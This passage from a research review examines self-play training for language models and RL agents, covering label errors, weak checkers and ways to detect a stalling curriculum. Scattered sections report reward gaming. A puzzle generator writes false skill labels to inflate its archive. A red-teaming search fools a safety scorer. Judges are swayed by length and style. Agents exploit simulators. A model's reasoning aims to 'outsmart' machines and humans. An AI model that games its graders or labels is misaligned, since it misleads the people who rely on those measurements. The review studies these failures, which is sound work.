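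Mishra tested the two changes separately on MATH-500, where R-Zero scored 79.6. Adding only the reward for rare topics raised the score to 80.5, while only starting from the latest solver lowered it to 79.1. Both changes together gave 81.0. The reward alone therefore added about four correct answers out of 500. MATH-500 comes from the same collection as the topic clusters, so it favours a reward for covering those topics.

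The result was also sensitive to the weight of the rarity term, which is 5 in the formula. With a weight of 3, the score was 79.8, about the same as R-Zero's. Weights of 1 and 8 gave lower scores, 78.3 and 78.8. A developer would have to find the right weight by trial and error, and a weight chosen for its score on one test may do less well on others.

### Disagreements about model size

Dineen et al. and Li et al. each ran ordinary R-Zero-style self-play for five iterations with the same two base models and got nearly opposite results. The table shows each solver's final gain, in points, over its untrained model.

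| Study | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Dineen and colleagues | 8.2 | 0.5 |
| Li and colleagues | 0.3 | 3.9 |

In one study the smaller model kept a large gain and the larger one barely improved, while in the other the smaller model lost its gain. The tests overlapped but weren't identical, and Dineen and colleagues trained the solver on the proposer's stated answers. Either difference could have affected the results, but neither study isolates them. The repairs can't be ranked by the size of their improvements, because each improvement depends on how badly ordinary self-play did in that set-up.

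The behavior of larger models is also hard to predict. Huang and colleagues found that bigger models resisted the decline for longer, but plotted this only up to 4 billion parameters. In Dineen and colleagues' experiments, the 8-billion-parameter proposer narrowed its range just as early as the 4-billion one and wrote easier questions. No model in the four studies' self-play experiments had more than 8 billion parameters. Most of the work on repairs has appeared only as preprints.

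The subject matter was equally narrow. All the proposers wrote mathematics problems with short final answers, which a program can easily compare. Solvers trained on these problems sometimes improved in other subjects. With dropout, the 8-billion-parameter solver scored about ten points higher than with ordinary self-play on a set of varied reasoning tasks and five points higher on medical questions, but 4.5 points lower on a test of everyday language understanding. These results don't show whether a proposer would repeat itself in the same way if it had to write medical questions. Two correct answers to a medical question may have few words in common, so the solver's level of agreement is harder to measure.

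## What happens when nothing outside the loop checks self-written problems?

R-Zero, the self-play system in which one model writes mathematics problems for another, has no answer key, so it can train the solver on unanswerable questions and wrong answers. This problem is separate from repetition, since a proposer can repeat itself and still write sound questions.

### Four questions with the same score

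Suppose a solver answers each of these questions ten times:

| Question | Six of the answers | The other four | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| A difficult but sound equation | The correct root | Four different slips | None |
| A car drives out at 30 km/h and back the same way at 60 km/h. What is its average speed? | 45 | 40 | The majority is wrong |
| Trees stand every 5 metres along a 50-metre path. How many trees are there? | 11 | 10 | The question doesn't say whether both ends have a tree |
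| A triangle has sides of 3, 4 and 8. What is its area? | 6 | "No such triangle" | The triangle can't exist |

Six answers agree in every row, so R-Zero gives all four questions the same uncertainty reward, 0.8, and keeps them for training. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which adapts R-Zero to questions about images, objects that the reward "captures only how confused the solver is". The paper is concerned with whether a question teaches tool use, but the reward also doesn't measure whether the question makes sense.

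In the second row, the pseudo-label is 45, but the correct average is 40 because the car spends twice as long at the lower speed. Each answer of 45 gets a reward of 1, and each answer of 40 gets 0. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward of 0.6, so before any rescaling it reinforces the wrong answers by 0.4 and discourages the right ones by 0.6. If eight of the next ten answers are 45, the question drops out of training because the solver seems to have nearly mastered it.

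Sampling more answers for a majority vote doesn't help when the solver's most likely answer is wrong. Suppose the correct answer is 40, and the solver answers 40 with probability 0.4 and 45 otherwise. The correct answer wins about 17 per cent of votes with ten samples, and about 2 per cent with a hundred.

*Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a reward for disagreement among several versions of the solver. This could help distinguish random slips from real differences between the versions. But different versions might also settle on different readings of the question about the trees, and the pseudo-label is still the majority answer across all versions.

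The system could instead use the proposer's own answer as the label, as Dineen and colleagues did. But GPT-5-mini disagreed with most of the answers from their larger proposers, so those answers aren't reliable labels either.

### How label accuracy changes during training

*AERO* (2026) measured the accuracy of majority-vote labels over five rounds of self-play with a 7-billion-parameter model. By the last round, only 35.06 per cent of the labels were correct, so a solver trained on them would have learned mostly from wrong answers. AERO's own labelling method, independent counterfactual correction, was more accurate in every round, but its accuracy also fell.

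The paper attributes the decline to harder questions, which is plausible because a proposer that targets the limit of the solver's ability will produce questions the solver often gets wrong. But a growing share of ambiguous questions could also lower the measured accuracy, and the comparison doesn't separate the two causes.

A model can still improve at first when some of its labels are wrong. Huang and colleagues report that after three iterations of R-Zero, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had improved by 3.81 points on general reasoning tests, even though the proposer wrote only mathematics questions. R-Zero's 4-billion-parameter model also improved before it declined, so a short run can look successful even if the labels are getting worse.

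Label accuracy can also rise. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) describes EasyRL, in which a model labels a fixed pool of existing problems instead of writing new ones. Over three iterations, the model's answers became more consistent and its labels more accurate, even as it selected harder problems for training. The problems didn't change in response to the model's weaknesses, so the model could catch up with their difficulty.

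Models trained with EasyRL still stopped improving. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) ran the method for longer with two mathematics models. By the third iteration, the smaller model's average score had risen from 37.1 to 40.3 and the larger one's from 45.3 to 50.6. Further iterations brought little improvement or made the models worse. Yu and colleagues suspect that errors in the labels had accumulated, but their curves show only the models' scores, which don't establish the cause.

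### What outside checks can certify

An outside check gets its result from something other than the model's own opinion. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) survey 1,250 papers and rank checks from strongest (formal verifiers) to weakest (a model's assessment of itself). They observe that systems with stronger checks have also shown stronger self-improvement. This is a pattern across papers rather than a controlled comparison, and subjects with good checkers may be easier to improve in.

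Each check certifies something different:

| Outside check | What it can certify | What it can't certify |
|---|---|---|
| Code executor | The output of a program for a given input | That the program is worth understanding |
| Proof checker | That a proof establishes a formal statement | That the statement is useful or means what its author intended |
| Optimisation solver | The best value that a set of formulas allows | That the formulas match the written problem |
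| Retrieved document | That a text supports an answer | That the text is true, or that no other answer fits |
| Human examples | Nothing about a particular new answer | That a new question resembling them is sound |

In Absolute Zero, one model writes reasoning tasks as code and solves them, and a code executor supplies the correct answers, so a vote can't make a wrong output count as correct. But the executor would also accept a pointless program that adds and subtracts the same number two hundred times. A solver might lose count and fail half the time, which would make the program look like a useful challenge.

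The executor doesn't check how the solver reached its answer either, so a correct output earns the same reward whatever the reasoning contains. Yu and colleagues cite a model trained with Absolute Zero that wrote, while reasoning, that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans".

A proof checker is stricter, because it tests every step of an argument written in a formal language. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf et al., 2025) applied formal verification to self-play. Even with a perfect checker, the proposer still chooses the statements, and it could keep writing variations on a known theorem. It could also write statements with contradictory assumptions, such as a number that is both even and odd. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so the checker would correctly accept a proof that teaches nothing about numbers.

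Documents can supply facts that the model doesn't know. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains a language model to answer questions by searching, using questions generated during training. The second iteration raised average scores by 4.93 per cent for one model size and 1.64 per cent for the other, but later iterations added little or nothing. The system mixes questions that require different numbers of linked facts. Other mixes did slightly better than the standard one on some of the complex tests, but the standard mix had the best overall average, so adding more questions that require several linked facts doesn't reliably improve the curriculum as a whole.

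Human examples can influence which questions a proposer writes. Yu and colleagues asked several language models for 1,000 questions each and measured the variety with the Vendi score, which estimates the number of distinct kinds of item in a set. Without examples, the highest scores were 12.0 for DeepSeek-V4 and 11.1 for GPT-5.5. The score rose to 29.1 when the questions drew on a whole set of 175 human-written seed instructions, which itself scored 20.0. Other ways of using the same seeds gave less variety, so variety also depends on how a system uses its examples.

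*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) followed a solver through 100 training steps, with new questions after every ten. The solver's accuracy reward dropped sharply each time the questions changed. The paper says this happened because the proposer was writing harder questions, but more ambiguous questions or worse labels would cause the same drop. The experiment didn't test whether the new questions had correct answers, and no model trained on them.

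### An optimisation solver as the answer key

The most detailed evidence on self-play with an outside check comes from Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*. Their system, OPT-Zero, trains a language model to turn a written planning problem into formulas and code. For example, a factory may want to know how many units of each product to make from limited materials and labour. The system works as follows:

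1. The proposer writes a story, a set of formulas and a program that solves them.
2. A conventional optimisation program, Gurobi, solves the formulas. The system rejects a problem if the formulas have no solution or no finite best value.
3. The solver sees only the story and writes its own formulas and program.
4. The system compares the solver's best value with Gurobi's, allowing a difference of 1 per cent.

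A single 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model played both roles for 15 iterations. Its score on 1,492 test problems from other sources rose from 68.4 to 90.3 per cent, so what it learned from self-written problems carried over to problems written by others. StepORLM, a competing model trained on about 50,000 annotated examples, scored 90.4 per cent.

Gurobi can certify the best value for the formulas, but it can't check whether they match the story. The proposer's instructions require every number in the formulas to appear in the story, but no separate check enforces this. If the story leaves out a cost, the solver can't recover the intended problem.

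Jiang and colleagues recorded how often the current solver succeeded in eight attempts at each problem that Gurobi had accepted:

| Successful attempts out of eight | Share of problems |
|---|---|
| 0 | 55.7% |
| 1 to 6 | 32.3% |
| 7 or 8 | 12.0% |

These figures combine all 15 iterations, so they don't show whether the problems became easier or harder over time. The system discards problems that the solver never solves, which removes stories that make success impossible but also some hard problems that the solver could occasionally solve. The results don't show how many of the unsolved problems were hard and how many had faulty stories.

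Ambiguous stories can survive this filter. In one published example from the fifth iteration, a delivery company must divide up to 20 routes among nine types of goods. Electronics "generate a profit of $50,000", but it is unclear whether this is for each route or for the whole category. The best total is $1,080,000 if profits are counted for each route, and $355,000 if they are counted once for each category that gets at least one route. If a solver guesses the intended reading half the time, the problem will look moderately difficult.

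The system has one clear advantage over R-Zero here. Its labels come from the proposer's formulas, so if most of the solver's attempts use the wrong reading, their shared answer doesn't become the label.

### Ten constraints, seven of them irrelevant

A problem can also have a correct answer and a clear story and still be much simpler than it looks. Jiang and colleagues present a problem from the final iteration as an example of growing complexity. A company is planning a hackathon with nine categories of project and must choose how many projects to run in each at the lowest total cost. There are ten constraints. Three of them require at least one project from each of these groups:

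| Group | Cost per project |
|---|---|
| Algorithms, mobile apps, cybersecurity | 2, 5, 8 |
| Machine learning, data visualisation, connected devices | 3, 6, 9 |
| Web development, blockchain, AI ethics | 4, 7, 10 |

The cheapest plan takes one project from the cheapest category in each group, for a total of 2 + 3 + 4 = 9. The other seven constraints are upper limits, such as a maximum of eight projects overall, and none of them affects the answer because this plan has only three projects.

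The proposer's reward encourages this kind of complexity. It measures the number of variables and constraints, the number of variables in each constraint, and whether the constraints share variables. The hackathon problem gets full marks for shared variables and for connections between constraints, which together make up 30 per cent of the structural score. No part of the reward tests whether removing a constraint would change the answer.

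This also weakens the check on the solver. The score for its program, which makes up 60 per cent of its reward, depends only on whether the program runs and gives the right value. A program that left out all seven upper limits would still return 9 and get full marks for the code.

Two other published examples have the same weakness. In a problem from the tenth iteration, the solver must choose the best combination from eight resources, but the five with the highest benefits already satisfy every limit. In the delivery problem, the company can fill the most profitable routes first if the profits are per route. Only the first and smallest of the four examples, with two products and two resources, requires a real trade-off.

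Four published examples can't show how common such problems were, and a model may still learn to translate stories into formulas from easy optimisation problems. MIPLIB-NL, a set of industrial-scale problems described in words, is a harder test and gives a better idea of the limits. After Jiang and colleagues trained a 31-billion-parameter model with OPT-Zero, its score on MIPLIB-NL rose from 8.92 to 11.74 per cent, or from 19 to 25 correct answers out of 213.

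### When a generator games its own labels

An outside checker for answers doesn't protect the other measurements in the loop. Pourcel, Colas and colleagues found this while developing ACES, a system that writes Python puzzles (*Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models*, 2023). Each puzzle is a short test program, and a solution is correct if the test returns "True".

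ACES tries to produce puzzles for many combinations of skills from a list of 20 programming skills, such as recursion or geometry. It repeatedly picks a target combination, shows a language model three existing puzzles from nearby combinations, and has the model write new ones. Another model attempts each new puzzle 50 times, and ACES discards the puzzle if every attempt fails. A language model labels the remaining puzzles with the skills they require, and ACES stores each puzzle by its labels.

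In early ACES experiments, the generator also wrote a description of each puzzle. It produced simple, generic puzzles and listed the target skills in the description, whether or not the puzzle needed them. The labelling model assigned skills based on these false descriptions. ACES then treated the puzzles as having rare skill combinations and used them more often as examples for generating new puzzles, which spread the false descriptions.

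Dharna and colleagues describe an especially severe case in which the archive began with only three puzzles. The generator added comments claiming that unrelated scripts required skills such as tree traversal. This filled most categories and made the collection look far more varied than it was. Python could still confirm that every solution worked, because the errors were in the labels.

Pourcel and colleagues separated labelling puzzles from generating them. A language model now describes each puzzle after the solver has solved it, without seeing which skills the generator was supposed to include. This stops the generator from copying its instructions into the label, but the labelling model can still make mistakes. They say only that the change mitigates the problem, and they warn that any system that optimises feedback from an AI model is open to similar gaming.

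Pourcel and colleagues also point out a possible exploit in the difficulty score, which rises as the solver's success rate falls. A puzzle could use a random number to accept an answer once in 50 attempts on average. It would have about a 64 per cent chance of being solved at least once and passing the filter, and would then usually get a very high difficulty score. They didn't observe this in their experiments, but the Python checker alone would not prevent it.

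The same problem can occur when a program searches for prompts that make a language model respond unsafely. In Rainbow Teaming, another case that Dharna and colleagues describe, a second model scored how unsafe each response was. The search found strange prompts that made this second model rate safe responses as unsafe, and the archive filled with attacks that didn't work. The researchers replaced the scores with a judge that compared responses, which was harder to exploit.

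### Tasks with no answer key

Writing a poem or proposing a scientific hypothesis has no single correct answer that a program can check. Yu and colleagues surveyed self-play research and found that most of it covers subjects with verifiable answers. Their own experiments address parts of the problem in other subjects, but they didn't train a complete self-play system on open-ended tasks.

They did measure how easily superficial features mislead AI judges. They selected 150 examples in which length, formatting or tone could tempt a judge to prefer the worse answer, with 50 examples of each kind. Nine models judged the examples with and without a rubric, a list of explicit criteria. The table gives the share of correct preferences for five of them and the average for all nine:

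| Judge | Without a rubric | With a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 37% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36% | 75% |
| GPT-5.1 | 54% | 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50% | 84% |
| RM-R1, a model built to score answers | 47% | 65% |
| Average of all nine | 47% | 75% |

If each example offers two answers, a judge that guessed would be right half the time. Without a rubric, the judges did slightly worse than that, as one might expect from examples chosen to mislead them. Rubrics helped every model, but the average judge still chose wrongly in a quarter of cases. The examples were also fixed, whereas a solver that trained against such a judge would have an incentive to find the kinds of answer that the judge still overrates.

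Yu and colleagues' other claims about open-ended self-play rest on argument and earlier research. They expect proposers to favour familiar, tidy tasks and neglect rarer ones, such as those involving subtle metaphors. Their measurements of variety are consistent with this, but cover only single rounds of question writing, so they don't show whether variety shrinks during training. Yu and colleagues argue that a proposer can't match open-ended tasks to the solver's ability, because there is no success rate to measure. They also warn, citing earlier work, that majority votes can reinforce consistent but wrong answers.

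They propose several remedies, including rewards for unusual tasks, separate detectors for answers that gain marks through length or style, and regular comparison of a model's confidence with its accuracy. They don't test any of these in a self-play loop. The last remedy also requires some answers already known to be right or wrong, which are hard to obtain for a poem.

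## How can a failing curriculum be detected?

Training reward is a poor guide to whether a curriculum still works, because the tasks or opponents change along with the learner. If seekers in hide-and-seek can see a hider 40 per cent of the time, the hiders average 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 reward per step. That average may stay at 0.2 if the hiders learn to build better shelters and the seekers learn to get into them, but it will also stay there if both teams stop learning. Baker and colleagues therefore consider reward insufficient for measuring progress when several agents learn together.

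A single learner can have the same problem. If the teacher always picks levels that the learner solves half the time, the success rate in training stays near 50 per cent whether the learner is mastering harder and harder levels or guessing at the same fork over and over.

In games, researchers can make the current agents play earlier versions of themselves. Elo, a rating system from chess, and the similar TrueSkill turn the results into a score. A rising score shows that the agents are beating their predecessors, but Baker and colleagues point out that it doesn't show whether they have learned a new skill or improved an old one. An exploit would also raise the score, since it helps agents win.

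Baker and colleagues also tracked how far the agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked. When hiders began to build shelters, they moved and locked far more boxes during the preparation phase. But when seekers learned to ride boxes across the floor, box movement rose only slightly, which someone who wasn't watching the games could easily have missed. Researchers have to design such statistics for each environment, which takes more work as environments grow.

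### Counting new tasks

ANNECS, which stopped rising in the original POET, counts novel solved levels and doesn't rely on reward. Wang and colleagues test each level on the agents from the same run, so the count depends on what those agents can do. If every walker in a run shuffles along on its knees, a low step may count as a new challenge even though a walker from another run would step over it. A level also counts as solved if an agent crosses it by exploiting the simulator.

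When the count stops rising, it would help to locate the fault by measuring how many candidate levels pass the difficulty test and how many of those the agents never solve. If few candidates pass, the generator is probably having trouble finding suitable levels. If many pass but stay unsolved, the learner is more likely to be the limiting factor.

### Trying the learner on other tasks

A transfer test measures whether training on the curriculum helps with tasks outside it. Baker and colleagues designed five such tests and compared agents trained in hide-and-seek with agents that started from scratch and agents previously trained with rewards for reaching situations they had rarely visited.

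| Test | What the agent has to do | Result for hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes slide left or right behind a wall and predict how many went each way | Slightly worse than agents rewarded for exploring |
| Lock and return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both groups |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order it must discover, using ramps to get between rooms | Slightly better than both groups |
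| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both groups |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final reward as agents starting from scratch, but slightly slower to learn |

The differences were modest, and most of the tests used only three runs. The last result is the most surprising, because the hiders had spent hundreds of millions of episodes building shelters. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too entangled to reuse easily. They had also reset the final layer of each network before the tests, so the agents had to relearn how to turn perceptions into actions. A weak result therefore doesn't prove that an agent lacked the skill.

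Repeating the tests during training gives more information than a single test at the end. When Baker and colleagues tested agents from each stage of hide-and-seek, they found a difference that the reward curve could not have shown. The agents' memory improved as training went on, but their ability to handle objects showed no such trend.

Transfer tests reveal an exploit only if the exploit stops working in the test. The five transfer tests for the hide-and-seek agents used the same actions and kinds of object as the game, so an agent could still have ridden a box wherever it found one next to a ramp. Trials on real robots are better at revealing exploits, and they did expose policies that had learned to exploit errors in a learned world model.

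### Looking at the worst levels

Researchers who train learners in mazes have usually tested them on a small set of hand-designed layouts. Rutherford and colleagues object that the choice of layouts is arbitrary, so the results may be a poor guide to performance on other levels. They also object that these tests don't measure whether learners trained by regret-based teachers can cope with the worst solvable level as well as typical ones, which is the main claim made for those teachers.

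Their alternative borrows a measure of risk called conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average result over the worst cases. It works as follows:

1. Generate 10,000 random levels that are known to have a solution.
2. Run the learner ten times on each level.
3. Select the α per cent of levels with the lowest success rates.
4. Run the learner again on those levels and report its average success rate.

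The second run is needed because a learner will do badly on some levels only through bad luck. Suppose it has a 90 per cent chance of success on each attempt at any level. If it attempts each of 10,000 levels ten times, it will succeed six times or fewer on about 128 of them. The worst 1 per cent of levels would then show an average success rate of about 58 per cent, although all the levels are equally hard. On the second run, the average for those levels would return to about 90 per cent.

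This protocol revealed the advantage of Sampling for Learnability in Minigrid, where tests on hand-designed mazes had not shown it, and in single-robot JaxNav, where the average over all levels (α = 100) had not shown it. A developer who looked only at the averages would have thought the curricula were equally good.

The protocol tests each learner on its own worst levels, so it doesn't compare methods on the same levels. Rutherford and colleagues therefore also compared the methods in pairs, counting the levels that each solved more often than the other. All the methods solved a large share of the levels, but Sampling for Learnability had the higher solve rate on more of the rest.

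The sample is still limited to what the random generator produces. If a useful layout, such as a locked door across the only route, appears once in 100,000 levels, a sample of 10,000 has about a 10 per cent chance of including it. A person can draw that layout, so hand-designed levels remain useful for testing a particular skill.

The protocol also requires a way to tell which levels are solvable. A program can check a maze by searching for a path. For levels with four robots, Rutherford and colleagues checked each robot's path separately, which doesn't rule out levels where the robots block one another.

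### Measuring the variety of written questions

When a language model writes the tasks, researchers can check the text for repeated wording with Self-BLEU, introduced in *Texygen* (2018). Self-BLEU uses BLEU to measure how much each text's words and phrases overlap with those of all the others, then averages the results. A lower score means more varied wording.

Self-BLEU results depend on the length of the phrases compared. In one *Texygen* comparison of two text generators, TextGAN looked more varied than LeakGAN with phrases of up to two words (0.942 against 0.966, where lower means more varied), but less varied with phrases of up to three words (0.931 against 0.913). *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) cites earlier research in which Self-BLEU was weak at detecting mode collapse, where a generator keeps producing a few kinds of output. Self-BLEU is also slow to calculate for large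 collections, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of texts, as *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) notes.

The Vendi score estimates how many distinct kinds of question a set contains. A score of m means that the set is as diverse as m completely dissimilar items, according to *The Vendi Score* (2022). To calculate it, a program converts each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and builds a table of the similarities between all pairs. It then finds the table's eigenvalues, which show how much of the set lies along each independent direction of variation, and scales them to add up to 1. If λᵢ is the i-th scaled eigenvalue,

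Vendi score = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ).

The score for n questions ranges from 1, if they are all identical, to n, if they have nothing in common. Suppose a set of 100 questions contains four unrelated kinds, and questions of the same kind count as identical. The score is 4 if there are 25 of each kind, but only about 1.2 if there are 97 of one kind and one of each of the others, because the score depends on how often each kind occurs.

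*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) reports that the time taken by the slowest step of the calculation grows with the cube of the number of questions, so doubling the set can take eight times as long. Dineen and colleagues limited each calculation to 5,000 questions.

They also calculated the score for all the questions written up to each point in a run, taking a random sample of 2,000 from the pool each time:

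| Proposer | First iteration | First three iterations | All five iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, full vocabulary | 44.6 | 48.9 | 52.1 |
| 4 billion parameters, 25% of tokens removed | 61.5 | 68.6 | 70.2 |
| 8 billion parameters, full vocabulary | 40.0 | 42.1 | 42.2 |
| 8 billion parameters, 25% of tokens removed | 51.1 | 56.0 | 57.2 |

With its full vocabulary, the larger proposer added almost no variety after the first iteration, a clear sign of stagnation. The evidence is weaker for the smaller proposer, whose score was still rising at the fifth iteration, although Dineen and colleagues describe it as levelling off after two or three.

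Self-BLEU and the Vendi score measure how varied the questions are, so a set of random strings could score well even though a model would learn nothing useful from it. Epiplexity, defined in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), is meant to measure what a model with limited computing power can learn from data, excluding random, unpredictable content. Dineen and colleagues estimated it by training a fresh copy of the base model to predict the text of the questions. They recorded its error on each batch before it trained on that batch, continued training until it stopped improving on questions it hadn't seen, and subtracted the final error from the first.

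The following invented figures, in bits per token, show why the subtraction is useful:

| Question set | Error at first sight | Error after training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One template with different numbers | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Random digits | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0 |
| Varied, well-structured problems | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

The model learns the template almost immediately, so its average error is low from the start. It never learns to predict the random digits. Only the third set gives it much to learn.

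According to *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026), self-play stagnates when the learnable information in its data stops increasing, so even a steady epiplexity, the measure of that information, is a warning. But Dineen and colleagues' version of the measure uses a model that learns to predict questions, not to solve them, so a proposer could raise the score by writing richer stories around the same mathematics.

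### Why wording measures missed the collapse

Dineen and colleagues found that in ordinary self-play, the Vendi score and epiplexity showed a collapse between the first and second iterations, while Self-BLEU stayed flat throughout. Self-BLEU stayed flat partly because of the surface illusion that Li and colleagues described, in which a task has a new story but can be solved with the same method as earlier tasks.

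The reward probably made this worse. R-Zero's repetition penalty also uses BLEU, so training pushes the proposer to vary its wording by nearly the same measure that Self-BLEU uses. Self-BLEU therefore can't serve as an independent check.

Wording can't be the whole explanation, because the novelty rate also stayed flat. This is the share of questions that differ enough in meaning from their closest match in earlier iterations. Since each question is compared only with its closest match, a hundred questions on a single topic can all count as novel if each differs just enough from that match.

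Self-BLEU was about half as high with vocabulary dropout, which removes random tokens, as without it. A researcher who followed only the ordinary run would have seen the score stay flat and had no reason to worry. It therefore helps to compare the score with that of another run or of questions written by people, as well as tracking it over time.

None of these measures detected that the proposer's answers were becoming less accurate. Dineen and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini solve the questions independently and compared its answers with the proposer's. For the larger model in ordinary self-play, agreement fell from 81 per cent in the first iteration to 46 in the second and 38 in the fifth. With dropout it fell from 62 to 32 per cent, so the more varied curriculum had more wrong answers. In one example, Sophie buys 126 seeds and plants 34 on Saturday and 58 on Sunday. The proposer gave 92 as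 the number left, while the solver correctly answered 34 in all ten attempts.

### Correcting a run while it is under way

At least two systems from 2026 use a measure of variety to steer the proposer during training. Li and colleagues' R-Diverse lowers the reward for questions that resemble earlier ones, and Mishra's Prism raises it for questions on neglected topics. Prism updates its topic counts after every batch, shrinking the old counts by 1 per cent. If the proposer abandons a topic, the topic's count halves after about 69 batches, and the reward for returning to it grows.

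Dineen and colleagues warn that a repair made after the first iteration may come too late, so correction within an iteration may be necessary. They also tried a schedule that began by removing 25 per cent of tokens and relaxed to none by the fifth iteration. On a set of four mathematics tests, the solver peaked at the third iteration instead of the fifth. Its results on OlympiadBench varied less between iterations, by 3.0 points instead of 6.4. But the schedule was fixed in advance, so it did not respond to any measurement.

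*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) recommends an alarm system for models that train on their own output. Developers would track variety and the coverage of rare cases in every round, with green, amber and red thresholds for each measure. If a measure turned red, they would reduce the share of generated data, then make the model's sampling more random. This advice is untested, and the second step can backfire, as it did when Dineen and colleagues raised the proposer's sampling temperature too far.

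None of these four studies tests a rule that stops self-play when a measure crosses a threshold. A simpler precaution is to test the solver after every iteration and keep the best version. In Li and colleagues' experiments, models trained with R-Zero typically levelled off or got worse after three iterations, so a developer could have kept an earlier version. The developer would need one set of problems to choose the version and another to report its score, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be partly luck. Dineen and colleagues avoided this bias by reporting only the final iteration.

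The table matches each failure to a measure that can reveal it.

| Failure | Measure that can reveal it | What the measure can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The generator runs out of new levels | Count of novel solved levels | Levels that are new but not worth learning |
| The learner reaches its limit | Number of suitable levels that stay unsolved | Whether the network, the body or the training time is to blame |
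| Levels are impossible | Solvability check, or success by a second learner | Hard levels that neither the check nor the second learner can solve |
| Levels are too easy | The current learner's success rate on its training levels | Levels that the learner solves through an exploit |
| Success depends on a guess or on chance | Success rate before and after a short period of practice | Levels that require another skill first |
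| A good average hides weak spots | Success on the worst of many random solvable levels | Layouts that the random generator rarely produces |
| The learner exploits the simulator | Watching its behaviour, or testing it where the flaw is absent | Flaws that training and test share |
| Questions repeat the same few ideas | Vendi score of all questions so far, or comparison of solution methods | Different stories that need the same method, if the score compares only the text |
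| Questions are ill-posed or have wrong answers | Independent solution by another model or a formal checker | Mistakes that both models make, or formulas that don't match the story |
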